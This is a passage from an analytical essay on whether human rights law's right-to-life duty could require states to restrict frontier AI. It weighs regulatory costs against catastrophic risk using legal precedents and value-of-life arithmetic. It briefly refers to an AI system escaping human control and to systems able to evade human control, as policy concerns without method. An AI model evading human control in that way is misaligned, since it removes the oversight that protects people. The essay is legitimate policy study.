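The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of eighteen independent experts, interprets the Covenant. It set out its view of Article 6 in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. General comments are not binding in the way that judgments are, but they are the leading guide to what the Covenant means. The table compares the Committee's wording with that of the three regional systems.

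| Body | Danger that triggers the duty | Limit on the burden | AI host states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Real and immediate risk, for the operational duty | No "impossible or disproportionate" burden | United Kingdom, France |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Reasonably foreseeable threat | No "disproportionate" burdens | United States, United Kingdom, France |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Real and immediate risk | No impossible or disproportionate burden | None of the four |
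| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | Immediate threat that the authorities knew or ought to have known about | None stated | None of the four |

The Committee left out "impossible", but this makes little difference, because it asks only for "reasonable" measures and an impossible measure cannot be reasonable. An earlier draft also excused states from "unreasonable" burdens, which would have given them slightly more leeway.

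The lower threshold is more important. Suppose government scientists report that within five years an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the *Osman* test, the government could answer that it has no operational duty because no attack is close. Under the Committee's test the threat is already foreseeable, so the government has to argue about which measures are reasonable, and the burden limit matters more. The difference is smaller when the claim is about licensing laws, because the European framework duty does not require an immediate risk either.

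The Committee's text refers to burdens on "them", meaning the states, which favours the narrow reading that leaves out private losses, such as a company's. But a state is more than its "authorities", the word used in *Osman*, so a government could argue that a recession burdens the state as a whole.

### Where the UN Committee leaves out the limit

Several passages of the general comment have no burden clause. States may not plead a lack of money to reduce their duty towards detainees, the same rule as in the European prison cases. They must also take "all necessary measures" to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups. If a model gave serious help to people trying to make biological weapons, an applicant could cite this passage to argue that the burden limit does not apply. The government could fairly answer that the Committee tied these measures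 to states' existing obligations under weapons treaties, and that a general-purpose model is not a weapon.

The passage on autonomous weapons is stricter about proof. In the Committee's view, states should not develop weapon systems that lack human compassion and judgment unless it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life, so whoever wants to build the weapon has to show that it is lawful. A similar rule for frontier AI would require a government to show that a model was safe before allowing a company to train it. But the Committee was writing about machines designed to kill and gave no sign that it would extend the rule to civilian software.

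The Committee's most useful demands for an ordinary AI claim are less burdensome. States should prepare contingency plans for man-made disasters, such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. For activities likely to harm the environment significantly, they should carry out impact assessments, consult other states and give due regard to the precautionary approach. A plan for an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals or power stations would plainly fit the first demand.

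States must also ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, respect the right to life of people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. This would cover a model trained in California that contributed to deaths in Kenya. The United States objected to this reading and to the Committee's view of private companies while the comment was still a draft. Its objection about people abroad would do little to protect it against a claim over a worldwide catastrophe, which would also kill people in the United States.

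### The Americas and Africa

The UN Human Rights Committee cited the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, not *Osman*, for its burden limit. That court hears cases under the American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States signed in 1977 but never ratified. The cited case, *Sawhoyamaxa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2006), concerned people living in destitution beside a road while they tried to recover their ancestral land. The Inter-American Court kept the European court's *Osman* formula but replaced one of the reasons for it, the difficulty of policing, with the difficulty of planning and adopting public policies. This helps a government defending its choices on AI, since regulation is public policy, not police work. Paraguay still lost, because it knew how the community was living.

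The court had adopted the *Osman* approach earlier that year in *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia*, a case about villagers whom paramilitaries abducted and killed. The court also counted against Colombia the fact that the state had helped create the danger by encouraging armed self-defence groups to form. A government that subsidises AI developers or buys their most dangerous products might face a similar argument, though paying for research is very different from arming civilians.

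*González et al. ("Cotton Field") v. Mexico* (2009) shows how much the threshold can matter. It concerned three young women who were abducted and murdered in Ciudad Juárez, where many other women had already been killed in the same way. The Inter-American Court held that Mexico had known of the general danger, but not of a real and immediate risk to these three women before they disappeared. It found that the duty to protect them arose once their families reported them missing, after which the police did little. A claimant with evidence only of a general danger from AI would face the same obstacle in that court.

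In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Inter-American Court called for enhanced due diligence because the threat is so grave. As in *Kurt v. Austria*, the burden a state must accept rises with the danger.

The African Commission's general comment has no burden clause. Under paragraph 38, a state is responsible for deaths from an immediate threat if officials knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the precautions that could be expected of them. This wording is the strictest of the four versions, but the difference is probably small in practice, because nobody expects a state to take impossible or extremely expensive precautions. The Commission also refers to due diligence and reasonable steps elsewhere in the comment, and says it did not intend to create new standards. The missing clause is therefore weak evidence that African governments must protect life whatever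 the burden.

The wording of the limit would therefore rarely decide an AI case. A government that could convince the European Court of Human Rights that its burden was disproportionate could probably convince the UN Human Rights Committee too. But before the Committee it would lose some of its other defences, above all the argument that the danger is not yet immediate.

### Who could make a host state answer

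The differences in enforcement are much larger. A resident of London or Paris can rely on the European Convention in a national court and then apply to Strasbourg, where a judgment binds the state. Americans cannot complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not accepted the protocol that allows individuals to do so. The United States does accept complaints from other states that have accepted the same procedure, but if the two governments fail to settle, the Committee may only report the facts briefly and attach each side's submissions. The complaining state would not get a ruling on whether a licensing law would have been a disproportionate burden, and it would risk its relations with Washington.

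Americans can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which is separate from the court and applies a 1948 declaration to countries outside the American Convention. In 2011 it found that the United States had failed to protect three sisters in Colorado, who died after their father took them in breach of a restraining order that the police did not enforce. Their mother, Jessica Lenahan, had already lost in the US Supreme Court. An international body can therefore apply a duty to protect life to the United States, but the US government does not regard the Commission's findings as binding.

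Reporting is the more regular check. Parties to the Covenant report to the UN Human Rights Committee, which questions their officials and publishes its conclusions. The Committee cited its *Concluding observations on the fourth report of the United States of America* (2014) in its general comment when it described gun violence as a condition that can threaten the right to life. It could likewise ask the US government what it has done about the risk from frontier AI. The government could cite cost in its answer, but the Committee cannot order it to produce accounts or change its laws.

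The Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question each other at the UN Human Rights Council, covers all 193 UN members, including China, whether or not they have ratified the Covenant. But the country under review has to take part, and the United States stayed away in November 2025 and again on 10 November 2026. The Council then postponed the US review to 18–29 January 2027 without a vote, according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026). The State Department had told the Associated Press that it gave the body "no credibility" (*The US to Become First Nation to Fully Shun a UN*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) warned that the absence of consequences would encourage other countries to treat the review as optional.

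A burden limit mainly helps a government that has to defend itself before a body that can ask for figures on the burden. The United States and China seldom have to do this, so cost is more likely to stop restrictions there through politics than through law.

In Britain and France, by contrast, claims could reach American and Chinese models. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from foreign corporations operating on their territory, and a state can control which products companies sell to its residents. A British applicant could therefore argue that the United Kingdom should not admit a dangerous American model to its market without independent tests. The tests would burden the British authorities only modestly, and the developer could pay for them. They would do nothing about a model that causes a disaster during training in Texas, or one that a criminal uses from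 a country that never tested it.

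## How could the cost of AI restrictions be weighed against a small chance of a vast loss?

A British regulator that tested a foreign AI model before companies could sell it in Britain would have to pay some specialists. A ban on every model more capable than today's would also deprive millions of people of any benefits from the next models. A court cannot judge a state's plea of disproportionate burden until it knows which restriction the applicant wants.

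### Six measures, roughly in order of cost

| Measure | What developers must do or give up | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell a regulator about dangerous behaviour and accidents | Developers, and the state for staff to read the reports |
| Independent testing | Let outside experts examine a model before release | Developers, mainly through delay |
| Security rules | Protect models against theft and tampering | Developers |
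| Licences for large training runs | Get permission before training and accept conditions | Developers, if the state charges fees |
| Cap on computing power | Train no model above a set size | Developers, investors and future users |
| Moratorium | Stop training more capable models altogether | The same groups, suppliers and the wider economy |

The order in the middle is debatable, because security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service could cost a developer more than a lenient licence would.

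Duties to report and plan cost the least. Two American examples are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the draft of New York's RAISE Act. LawAI, a legal research group, describes both bills as "very light-touch and flexible". By its account, they would have required developers to publish a safety plan and act reasonably about the risk of large-scale disasters, but let them choose their precautions. Both bills also ruled out private lawsuits and capped the penalties.

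From the New World, a newsletter that opposes AI rules, cites an estimate that a single American reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or £114,000 at £100 an hour. The newsletter multiplies such costs across dozens of rules and tens of thousands of companies to reach billions of dollars. This cost is a fair objection to rules for every business that uses AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. If ten of them each spent £114,000 a year on reporting, the total would be £1.14 million.

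Suppose a licensing system employs a permanent staff of 200 specialists at £150,000 each, including offices and equipment, which costs £30 million a year. If developers spend another £170 million a year on meeting its conditions, the total is £200 million a year, or £2 billion over ten years. Hiring the specialists may be harder than paying them, because developers compete for the same experts. A government could cite a shortage of experts more convincingly than the salary bill, at least for the first year or two.

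The main burden of testing AI is delay. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers a similar burden, the production a factory loses when it stops work to fit a safety device. A company may count production as a cost if it is lost for good. If production is only postponed, as when oil stays in the ground during repairs, the company may count little more than the interest lost on the delayed income.

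Suppose a new AI model would earn £1 billion during the year before a better model replaces it, and tests delay its release by three months. If the full year of sales starts three months later, the delay costs about £9 million at an interest rate of 3.5 per cent. If a rival's model will still replace it on the original date, the developer loses a quarter of its sales, or £250 million. The second case is more realistic when only one country requires tests, and the first is more realistic when every developer faces the same delay.

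The cost of a moratorium depends on how much AI would have added to economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the informal term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, makes the optimistic assumption that transformative AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent, a one-year delay would leave output more than a fifth lower than it would have been, for as long as the fast growth lasted. If new models would add only half a percentage point to growth, the same delay would cost 0.5 per cent of output. In an economy of £3 trillion a year, about the size of Britain's, that is £15 billion a year, or roughly £100 billion over seven years.

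A government that claims the larger economic loss from restrictions also weakens its own case. AI that could make an economy grow by 30 per cent a year would have to be extremely capable, and extreme capability is also what makes people worry about catastrophe. The government could reply that a capable system need not be dangerous, but it could hardly dismiss the danger as science fiction while treating the growth as certain.

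### The value of a prevented death

To compare these costs with lives, officials use the value of a prevented death, which economists also call the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so they value preventing a death at £2 million. The method makes sense only for small risks, and nobody in the group has put a price on their own certain death.

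Officials estimate what people would pay by asking them or observing their behaviour. American agencies rely mainly on the higher wages paid in dangerous jobs. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million per death prevented, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. British values are much lower. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is human cost and £570,000 is financial cost.

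The Office for National Statistics' *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2025) put the population at 69,487,000 in mid-2025. If preventing one death is valued at a round £2 million, preventing 69 million deaths is worth £138 trillion. Removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of those deaths is worth a thousandth as much, £138 billion, and removing a 1-in-100,000 chance is worth about £1.4 billion. Using HSE's unrounded value and the unrounded population would raise these two figures to £157 billion and £1.6 billion.

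The table applies this to three of the measures, using the assumed costs above of £11 million for ten years of reporting, £2 billion for ten years of licensing and £100 billion for a one-year moratorium.

| Chance of killing everyone in the UK that a measure removes | Deaths prevented on average | Value | Reporting worth its cost? | Licensing? | Moratorium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 690,000 | £1.4 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
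| 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 | £138 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | £14 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 690 | £1.4 billion | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 69 | £138 million | Yes | No | No |

Licensing breaks even at a probability of 1 in 69,000 and the moratorium at about 1 in 1,400. The probability in the first column is the amount by which a measure reduces the chance of the loss, which may be much smaller than the chance itself. Reports, for example, reduce it only if somebody acts on them. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 100 but developers abroad carry on as before, a British moratorium might remove only a hundredth of that chance, or 1 in 10,000, which is too little to break even.

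Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, matters less than the probability of the loss. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit of £138 billion in ten years is worth £98 billion today. One percentage point of the rate already allows for the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out a project's value, so an analyst who estimates the risk from AI separately has to avoid counting it twice.

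The £138 trillion total should not be read literally, because it equals about 46 years of national output, more than any country could pay. People's willingness to pay also falls as their money runs out, so the method needs adjusting once the sums approach the size of the economy.

### What economists conclude from it

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method for disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They list projects the US government could fund for ten years, including vaccine prototypes, wastewater sensors for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the projects together to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of such a disaster during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

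On average that would save at least 181,500 Americans. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. When Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gains nothing until the tenth year, and discount at 7 per cent, the benefit falls to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They count only American lives, and about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

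Their figure of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1 in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. They think 1 in 200 is a better estimate.

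AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same arithmetic, that part is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by as little as 1 in 65,000. But the money would pay for research on safety and governance and would not stop anybody from training a model. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a different policy, one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, and they mention "very cautious regulation" of new technology as one of its burdens. Their calculation is therefore much better evidence for funding AI safety than for halting AI.

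A state might also act with others when it would not act alone. On the same conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. A moratorium is the obvious candidate, because all the participants would gain from the lower risk and none would lose customers to another participant.

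Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of Americans and led the country to give up about 4 per cent of a year's output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual output per person of $85,000. Spread over two decades, that sum could justify spending about 5 per cent of output a year on reducing the risk.

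That sum assumes that money can remove the risk, which Jones corrects with a model. In its simplest form, the amount a country should spend for each dollar it consumes is the product of three numbers:

- how well spending works, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent (he suggests at least 0.01);
- the size of the risk (1 per cent);
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption (about 180).

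Multiplying them gives 1.8 per cent. In the full model, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share falls to 8.3 per cent.

In Jones's model, with his other assumptions unchanged, a country should spend nothing on safety once the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, or 1 in 420. That threshold depends on his assumption that a country must spend a large part of its economy on safety to reduce the risk much. A cheap precaution that worked well would be worth buying at a much lower risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

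Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI development goes ahead. *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers whether it should go ahead, which bears more directly on a moratorium. It finds that transformative AI is worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even if it would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. Most people would not enjoy thirty times their present income thirty times as much, so a small chance of losing everything can outweigh a large gain in wealth.

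Jones reached a different answer in earlier work, finding that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. If new models would cure diseases, a moratorium would lead to deaths as well as lost income, so lives would be at stake on both sides of the calculation. As with the delayed cancer drug, though, a court might give this argument little weight if the cures were speculative or if the state could exempt medical research.

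### The probability in dispute

Estimates of the risk differ too widely for the economists' thresholds to settle the matter. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is lower than that of an asteroid strike, well below 1 per cent. The sceptics in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and expect researchers to have many chances to intervene first.

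If a British moratorium removed the whole danger, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would make its benefit £6.9 trillion, about 69 times the assumed cost of £100 billion. At 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be about a seventh of the cost. Both probabilities lie within the range that informed people defend. *The Economics of p(doom)* tries to avoid this problem by showing that society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on LeCun's estimate. But it uses probabilities of 1 per cent to represent his view, and the result does not follow if he thinks the danger is far smaller.

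Disagreement about the size of a risk does not always affect the decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against the danger that it helps somebody to cause a biological catastrophe. Forecasters with a record of accuracy put the average yearly death rate from such catastrophes at 0.0021 per cent, while experts in the field put it at 0.0385 per cent, about eighteen times as high. But the danger would cancel out the benefits only at 0.16 per cent, equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. Both estimates are well below that, so one can decide without knowing which is right. For frontier AI, some estimates of the danger are above the level at which it would cancel out the benefits and others are below it, so the disagreement does affect the decision.

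The estimates of AI risk are also poor evidence. They can't be based on past frequency, because AI has never caused an extinction. Shulman and Thornley report that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. A court would normally give little weight to an expert whose conclusion depended on how the question was phrased.

Very small probabilities raise another difficulty. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) considers how a court should handle a request to stop a particle accelerator because it might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. It values each of six billion lives at $5 million, a total of $30 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss is then an expected loss of $30 million, so a lawyer who could persuade a judge that the chance was not quite zero could stop almost anything. The American judge Richard Posner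 had used a lower value of life for very unlikely disasters, because people do not pay for safety in strict proportion to the risk. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss.

That seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on the probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, about an earlier particle collider, discusses a limit as strict as one in a million billion per year and acknowledges that cost-benefit analysis might find it excessive. On the British figures, removing a risk that small would be worth about 14 pence a year. The paper also argues against treating a cost-benefit result as reassurance, because a large benefit may justify taking a risk but cannot make the risk negligible.

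### Gross disproportion

British safety law favours taking precautions when risks are uncertain. An employer must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution. The employer may omit the precaution only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". An employer must therefore take a precaution even if its burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

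HSE quantifies this with a disproportion factor, the number of times the cost must exceed the benefit before the employer may refuse. Its example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years of operation. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

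Applying a factor of 10 to the British calculation would raise the value of removing a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone from £1.4 billion to £13.8 billion. The £2 billion licensing system would then pass even if it removed only about a seventh of that risk, but the moratorium would still fail at that probability. Estimates of the probability differ by much more than a factor of 10, so gross disproportion changes the answer only for measures of moderate cost.

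HSE's rules about proof may be more useful to an applicant than the factor. If the figures in an analysis might be three times too high or too low, an employer that has used mid-range figures has to show that the ratio of cost to benefit is more than three times the allowed ratio. Some credible estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a developer that relied on a mid-range estimate would have to show that a precaution cost more than a thousand times its benefit. It could never show this for a reporting duty. HSE also does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a reason for ignoring established good practice or running an intolerable risk.

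HSE weighs only the duty-holder's own costs against the benefits to everyone. This resembles the narrow reading of the burden limit, under which the state may rely on the demands on its own money and staff but not on companies' losses. Under safety law, however, the developer is the duty-holder, so it could count its own lost sales, though not the inconvenience to its customers.

The gross disproportion test binds employers and other duty-holders, not the state when it decides what to regulate, and *Osman* refers to a disproportionate burden, not a grossly disproportionate one. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act that now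 governs workplace safety. An applicant could cite the test as evidence of what a careful state already demands of others, but not as the test that the European Court of Human Rights applies.

### Precaution, and the benefits it might cost

The precautionary principle allows officials to act against a danger without estimating how likely it is. States endorsed it at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, where they declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Officials therefore consider cost only when choosing among measures that would work, and they do not first have to show that the expected harm exceeds the cost of preventing it.

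Lawyers disagree about how much the principle demands. Druzin and colleagues describe three versions:

- **Permission.** A state may restrict a product although scientists disagree about its danger. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization has allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion.
- **Duty.** A state must act once there are plausible indications of a danger. The chamber for seabed disputes at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took this view of states that sponsor mining companies.
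- **Reversed proof.** A state must keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version lacks sufficient international support, although they favour it for AI developers, who know their products best.

The permission helps a government that wants to restrict AI defend itself against companies that challenge it in court. Only the other two help an applicant whose government refuses to impose restrictions. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks seriously and inform the public. That judgment concerned the right to private and family life, and the steps Romania had failed to take would have cost little.

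Critics of the principle say that it ignores the downsides of caution. The American legal scholar McGinnis makes this argument against AI regulation in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). Druzin and colleagues quote him contrasting "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of any consensus that existential risks exist. He adds that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, that national rules might leave hostile states ahead, and that no international agreement could work because countries could not inspect each other's laboratories. He would rather subsidise safe AI than regulate.

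The comparison between certain benefits and speculative harms works for models that already exist, because people use them now and a ban would take those benefits away. But a rule about frontier training runs mainly affects models that nobody has built, whose benefits are also forecasts. McGinnis's claim that the risks are "not imminent" dates from the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

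His practical objections are better, but they do not apply equally to all six measures. Regulators must identify dangerous research in advance to ban it, but not to require accident reports or tests of finished models. The danger from hostile states and the difficulty of checking on them are strong objections to a cap or moratorium by one country, but hardly count against a test before sale. His own proposal would cost public money, which clearly falls within the burden limit.

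In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and opponents of AI regulation cite him for that. Druzin and colleagues point out that these opponents leave out his exception, the "anti-catastrophe principle". Under this principle, regulators facing a possible catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability should keep a large margin of safety and require less evidence that the harm is likely. They should still choose the least expensive way to achieve that margin.

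Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's principle justifies regulating AI to prevent extinction. That follows only if the probability of extinction is unknowable. Many experts do estimate it, and the principle has no rule for cases where their estimates differ widely. Sunstein also prefers the least expensive means, which favours tests and licences before a moratorium. A government could also argue that restrictions risk a different catastrophe, in which a hostile state builds the most powerful AI because others held back. The principle would then support caution about both AI and restrictions on it.

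Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, argues more modestly that regulators need not wait for a precise calculation of the danger, but might still reasonably decide that the uncertain benefits outweigh the uncertain harms.

### Do judges calculate like this?

In the right-to-life cases, courts have not weighed cost against risk by putting a value on a life and multiplying it by a probability. The Grand Chamber thought that gas extraction at Ümraniye was affordable without estimating its price, and the Dutch judges ordered a cut in emissions without a serious estimate of what it would cost. The EU's General Court has gone further in rejecting this method, interpreting precaution as giving health and safety precedence over economic interests. The European Commission likewise said in 2000 that proportionality cannot be "reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".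 Even in Britain, where the judgment in *Edwards* describes a computation, HSE says that the courts look at all the circumstances of the case.

Judges have a good reason for this. A human rights claim concerns what the state owes to a person, whereas cost-benefit analysis adds up small risks to many people. Removing a 1-in-100,000 chance that everyone in Britain will die is worth £1.4 billion on the official figures, but the danger to each resident is very small. It is roughly a twelfth of an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads, based on Shulman and Thornley's count of about 41,000 road deaths a year among 330 million Americans. A court would hardly call that a real and immediate risk. Adding up the lives is more natural under the framework duty, which concerns whether the law protects the population as a whole.

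A court could still use the calculation to test a government's claims without adopting it as law. Suppose a government refuses a licensing system that would cost £2 billion, while its own scientists estimate that the system would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. By the government's own measure, the benefit would be 69 times the cost. The court could then ask why the government spends so much less on this danger than on roads and factories, without having to choose a value for life or a probability itself.

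A government could not settle the argument with an unfavourable benefit-cost ratio either. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed thresholds for these ratios in British policy and says that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money. A minister who called a measure disproportionate only because it cost slightly more than its estimated benefit would be applying a stricter rule than the Treasury does.

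This kind of review works best when the answer does not depend on whose probability estimate is right. Ten years of reporting by ten developers would be worth its £11 million cost if it reduced the chance of the loss by 1 in 12 million, so a judge could reject a plea of cost without deciding whether LeCun's or Ord's estimate is closer to the truth. The moratorium would have to reduce that chance by about 1 in 1,400. Before ruling that a government had to impose one, a court would have to find that it would remove at least that much risk, even though experts' estimates can change with the wording of a survey.

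## Would the limit defeat a state duty to restrict frontier AI?

The burden limit would probably defeat a duty to impose a two-year ban on companies training more capable AI models, but not a duty to make developers report accidents and let outside experts test their models. A duty to license large training runs is harder to predict. No court has ruled on any of these duties, so these predictions rest on cases about other dangers.

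### The published case for a duty

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest published argument that states must regulate AI to prevent human extinction. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life because human rights courts can already hear complaints, whereas it may be hard to find another international tribunal with the power to apply the principle. Their argument about the right to life has four steps:

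1. Human rights treaties bind states and not companies, but a state has to protect people from companies on its territory.
2. The threat need not come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to mudslides, so it could also cover an AI system that has escaped human control.
3. The threat need not be certain or close, because human rights bodies increasingly require precautions against grave but uncertain dangers.
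4. The state therefore has to keep assessing the risk and pass laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of AI development. If an AI system attacks people, the state has to investigate and prosecute those responsible.

The claim that the threat need not be close is the most disputable. Druzin and colleagues find Osman's "real and immediate risk" test too restrictive and prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's test of reasonably foreseeable threats. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which residents of low-lying islands complained about rising seas and the Committee considered threats ten to fifteen years away. But the Committee thought this period left Australia time to protect the islanders, and it found no breach of the right to life. A government could likewise argue that it still had time to act if the danger from AI were ten years off, but not if its own advisers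 expected it within two.

Another case they cite helps governments. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had not shown that the plant put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. The risk of a nuclear accident, like that of an AI catastrophe, is a small chance of a very large loss. However, the case concerned the right to a court hearing, and the Court decided it seven years before *Öneryıldız*, which applied the duty to protect life to dangerous industries.

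Druzin and colleagues quote the phrase "real and immediate risk" from paragraph 116 of *Osman*, but their discussion of state duties leaves out the burden limit, which is in the same paragraph. The omission matters because two of their other main authorities, *Budayeva* and the UN Committee's general comment, also contain a version of the limit. Druzin and colleagues do discuss the precautionary principle's call for cost-effective measures, but unlike the burden limit, that call does not cap what a goal may cost.

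They come closest to the question of burden when they argue that no aim of AI research could justify human extinction, because extinction would be inherently disproportionate. Few would disagree, but a state that allows AI development is accepting some chance of extinction, and a court would have to weigh that chance. Governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them, and this isn't generally thought to violate the right to life.

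Their article leaves the form of regulation open and invites other scholars to examine it. A state could comply with a duty to regulate by passing a reporting law or by halting an industry, so nobody can test their conclusion against the burden limit without first choosing a measure. Sancin (2024), introducing a symposium on AI and the right to life in *Agora*, wrote that no in-depth research on the subject existed. The symposium's contributions covered autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid and space missions, among other topics.

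### What official bodies have said

A parliamentary committee of MPs and peers has since proposed restrictions as strict as any that an applicant might ask a court to order. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) calls for a new AI Bill and a single regulator for the United Kingdom. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Bill would prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

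Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the regulator could order companies to withdraw systems from the market. Developers of powerful models would also have to submit new models to the AI Security Institute, a government body that now tests models only when companies agree.

The committee used the word "burdens" in a different sense from the judges in *Osman*. It wants the Bill to avoid unjustified burdens on businesses, especially small ones. This is advice to Parliament about private costs, whereas the *Osman* limit restricts what a court can demand of public authorities. The committee's summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and does not mention the right to life. The proposed ban is therefore weak evidence of what Article 2 requires, but better evidence that such a law is possible, since MPs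 and peers from several parties recommended one.

The committee's finding about existing law would help an applicant more. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), existing British safeguards are ill-equipped to prevent the risks to human rights from AI. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of dangerous ones, according to Mondaq's summary. The framework duty requires licensing and supervision of dangerous activities, so the lack of these powers is the kind of gap for which Turkey and Italy lost their cases.

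The British government denies that there is a breach. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the country "already complies with human rights obligations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). The government had two months to answer the committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

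Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in a September 2026 speech that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" on its safety and asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines.

Human rights law does not require a guarantee, because the duty to protect life is one of means, not of result. Farge's account of the speech includes nothing about how large a burden states must accept. The High Commissioner also has no power to decide cases, so a court would treat his words as a warning that governments had received, not as a ruling on their obligations.

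No claimant appears to have asked a court whether the right to life obliges a state to restrict frontier AI development.

### What the 2026 incidents prove

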